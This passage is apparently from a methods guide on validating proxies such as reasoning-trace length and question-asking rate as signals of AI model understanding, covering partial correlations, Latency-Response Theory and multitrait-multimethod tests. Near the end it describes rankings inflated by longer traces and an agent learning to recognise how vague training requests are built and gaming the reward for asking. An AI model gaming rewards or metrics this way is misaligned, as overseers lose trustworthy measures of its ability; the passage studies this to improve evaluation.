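It is harder to change only an agent's understanding of the subject. Researchers could give it a manual for the PDF software on a random half of the tasks. Because the manual would make the prompt longer, a fairer comparison would give it an irrelevant manual of the same length on the other half. Fine-tuning the agent on PDF repairs could teach it more, but might also change how much it writes or how often it asks questions.

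### Testing whether a proxy adds to difficulty

When researchers cannot control the tasks, they can adjust for difficulty statistically. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two things would be related if a third were held fixed. For a proxy P, failure F and difficulty D, it is

r(P, F given D) = [r(P,F) − r(P,D) × r(F,D)] / √{[1 − r(P,D)²] × [1 − r(F,D)²]}

Suppose that trace length and failure correlate at 0.5, and that each correlates with difficulty at 0.7. The partial correlation between trace length and failure, controlling for difficulty, is (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √(0.51 × 0.51) = 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. Despite its raw correlation of 0.5 with failure, trace length adds almost no information about failure once difficulty is known.

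This calculation needs many tasks to give a precise result. With 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.16, so the proxy might still add a little information. The formula also assumes straight-line relationships. If traces get longer and then shorter as tasks get harder, as they did on some of Apple's puzzles, the formula will not control for difficulty correctly.

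A more serious problem is that researchers never measure difficulty perfectly. They might use human solving time, which only partly reflects how hard a problem is for a model. The next table repeats the example with an imperfect measure in place of true difficulty, on the assumption that the measure's errors are random and unrelated to trace length or failure.

| Correlation between measured and true difficulty | Partial correlation after adjustment |
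|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |

If the measure used to adjust for difficulty correlates with true difficulty at 0.7, the adjusted correlation is still 0.34. Almost all of that is confounding that the adjustment did not remove, but a researcher could mistake it for evidence that trace length is related to something beyond difficulty.

Two separate measures of difficulty can help reveal the problem. Suppose human solving time and the failure rate of other models correlate at 0.49. If the two measures are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each correlates with true difficulty at √0.49 = 0.7. Averaging them would reduce the leftover correlation in the example from 0.34 to about 0.26, which is still far above 0.02.

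Researchers can also adjust for too much when they control for task difficulty. If they measure a task's difficulty by how often the model under study fails it, the adjustment also removes the effect of stable gaps in that model's knowledge, and a proxy that detected those gaps perfectly could seem useless. Measuring difficulty by how often a range of other models fail the task reduces this problem, although models trained on similar data may share the same gaps.

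### Modelling accuracy and length together

Researchers can estimate difficulty together with each model's ability, instead of adjusting for it afterwards. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this using answers and reasoning length. It adapts a method that psychologists use to analyse people's answers and response times on tests.

For model i and question j, the two main equations are

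probability of a correct answer = Φ(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ)

log(reasoning length) = ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ + random error

θ is the model's ability and τ is its speed; a slower model writes more tokens. Each question has its own easiness b and typical log length ω, while a and φ control how strongly ability and speed matter. Φ converts a score into a probability using the standard bell curve, so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 1 gives about 84%.

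Reasoning length affects the estimate of ability through ρ, the correlation between ability and speed across models. If ρ is −0.8, the value Xu and colleagues used in a simulation, a model one standard deviation slower than average has an expected ability 0.8 standard deviations above average before anyone grades its answers. The grades then raise or lower that estimate.

The size of this contribution follows from their formula for the precision of the ability estimate, which contains the term 1/(1 − ρ²). When the model's speed is well known, a ρ of −0.8 increases this term from 1 to about 2.8. A question with a = 1 that the model has an even chance of answering adds about 0.64. Knowing the model's speed adds about as much precision as three well-chosen questions, which is a lot on a five-question test but much less on a test with hundreds of questions.

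Xu and colleagues applied the method to more than 80 open models on four sets of mathematics problems. Models with higher estimated ability tended to write more, especially on the harder sets. Using length also improved predictions of which new questions a model would get right. The average error fell from 0.269 to 0.183, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is as wrong as possible.

The correlation is evidence that reasoning length is informative about a model's ability, at least within this sample. It does not show that writing more makes a model more able. The sample included some models trained for reasoning and some that were not. Such training tends to increase both accuracy and length, so it could account for much of the correlation.

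The table shows how the method changed the order of three models on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Model | Correct answers | Average length (tokens) | Order by answers alone | Order with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15 | 5,168 | First | Second |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 14 | 5,922 | Second | First |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | Third | Third |

The Instruct model moved ahead of the Thinking model although it got one fewer question right. Qwen3-32B wrote the most and stayed third, so the method does not reward length alone. Still, Xu and colleagues report that models with longer traces generally ranked higher under the method than on answers alone. A developer might therefore raise a model's ranking by lengthening its traces, even if its answers stayed the same.

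The method also assumes that ρ is the same for all models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models write long but mistaken traces on hard questions, which could violate this assumption. They suggest modelling the lengths of right and wrong answers separately.

Latency-Response Theory also assumes that once the model's ability and speed and the question's properties are known, the length of a particular trace gives no further information about whether its answer is right. The repeated attempts in *ShorterBetter* contradict this, since each model's wrong attempts at a problem were much longer than its right ones. More able models can write more on average even if each model's longest attempts are its worst. The theory represents the pattern across models but not the pattern within each model's attempts, so it is better suited to ranking models than to deciding which answers to check.

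Xu and colleagues also report better "validity", meaning more consistent estimates across different sets of questions, which psychologists would usually call reliability. When they divided 500 problems into five sets, including trace length made the ability estimates vary about 14% less. A model's typical trace length may be very stable, so including it could make the estimates more consistent even if length measured wordiness instead of ability.

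### Measuring two traits in two ways

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test that can detect this kind of mistake. In their multitrait-multimethod test, researchers measure at least two traits, each with at least two methods. Different measures of the same trait should agree, and should agree more strongly than measures of different traits that use the same method.

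For a coding agent, the traits could be grasp of the request and grasp of the subject. Researchers could measure grasp of the request by checking whether the agent restates the request correctly and whether it opens the code for the right export. They could measure grasp of the subject by checking whether it explains the fault correctly and whether it passes a separate set of repair tasks with unambiguous instructions. The first check for each trait uses the agent's writing, and the second uses its actions. These four measures have six pairwise correlations. The table gives two invented sets of results.

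| Pairs of measures | Measures that pass | Measures that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.62, 0.58 | 0.20, 0.24 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.65, 0.60 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.15, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.10 |

In the middle column, scores based on the agent's writing largely agree with scores based on its actions, both for how well it grasps the request and for how well it grasps the subject. In the last column, the two writing scores agree with each other much more than either agrees with the action score for the same trait. The writing scores there probably reflect how well the agent writes, regardless of what it has understood.

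The two traits may be related, because an agent that knows PDF software well may also be better at working out what a PDF request means. The correlations in the second and third rows therefore do not have to be zero, but they should be lower than those in the first row.

Agreement between two proxies can be misleading. Response latency and reasoning length usually rise together because each extra token takes time to produce, so their correlation is not independent evidence that either measures deliberation. A better comparison would use a measure that does not depend on how much the model writes, such as whether it can answer a new question that requires the same knowledge.

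### Repeating the test when something changes

A proxy that passes these tests has passed them only for the tasks, models and settings tested. Trace length predicted errors much better in mathematics than in some other subjects, and the ask rate depends on the software around a model. Researchers should therefore choose any threshold, such as the trace length that triggers a check, using one group of tasks and then test it on tasks they have not yet used.

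Developers should be especially careful when testing a proxy after training a model on it. Suppose an agent asks a question on 60% of vague requests and 15% of complete ones. If half of all requests are vague, there is an 80% chance that a request is vague when the agent asks. The developer then rewards the agent for asking, and the rates rise to 90% and 80%. The agent now asks about more of the vague requests, but the chance that a request is vague when the agent asks has fallen to 53%.

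The developer may avoid this by rewarding questions about vague requests and penalising questions about complete ones. The agent could then question vague requests more often without also questioning complete ones more often. But it might learn to recognise how the developer creates vague requests, such as by deleting words and leaving awkward sentences, and still miss the omissions that real users make. To check for this, the developer can keep a set of naturally vague and complete requests out of training and measure how often the agent questions each kind after each update.
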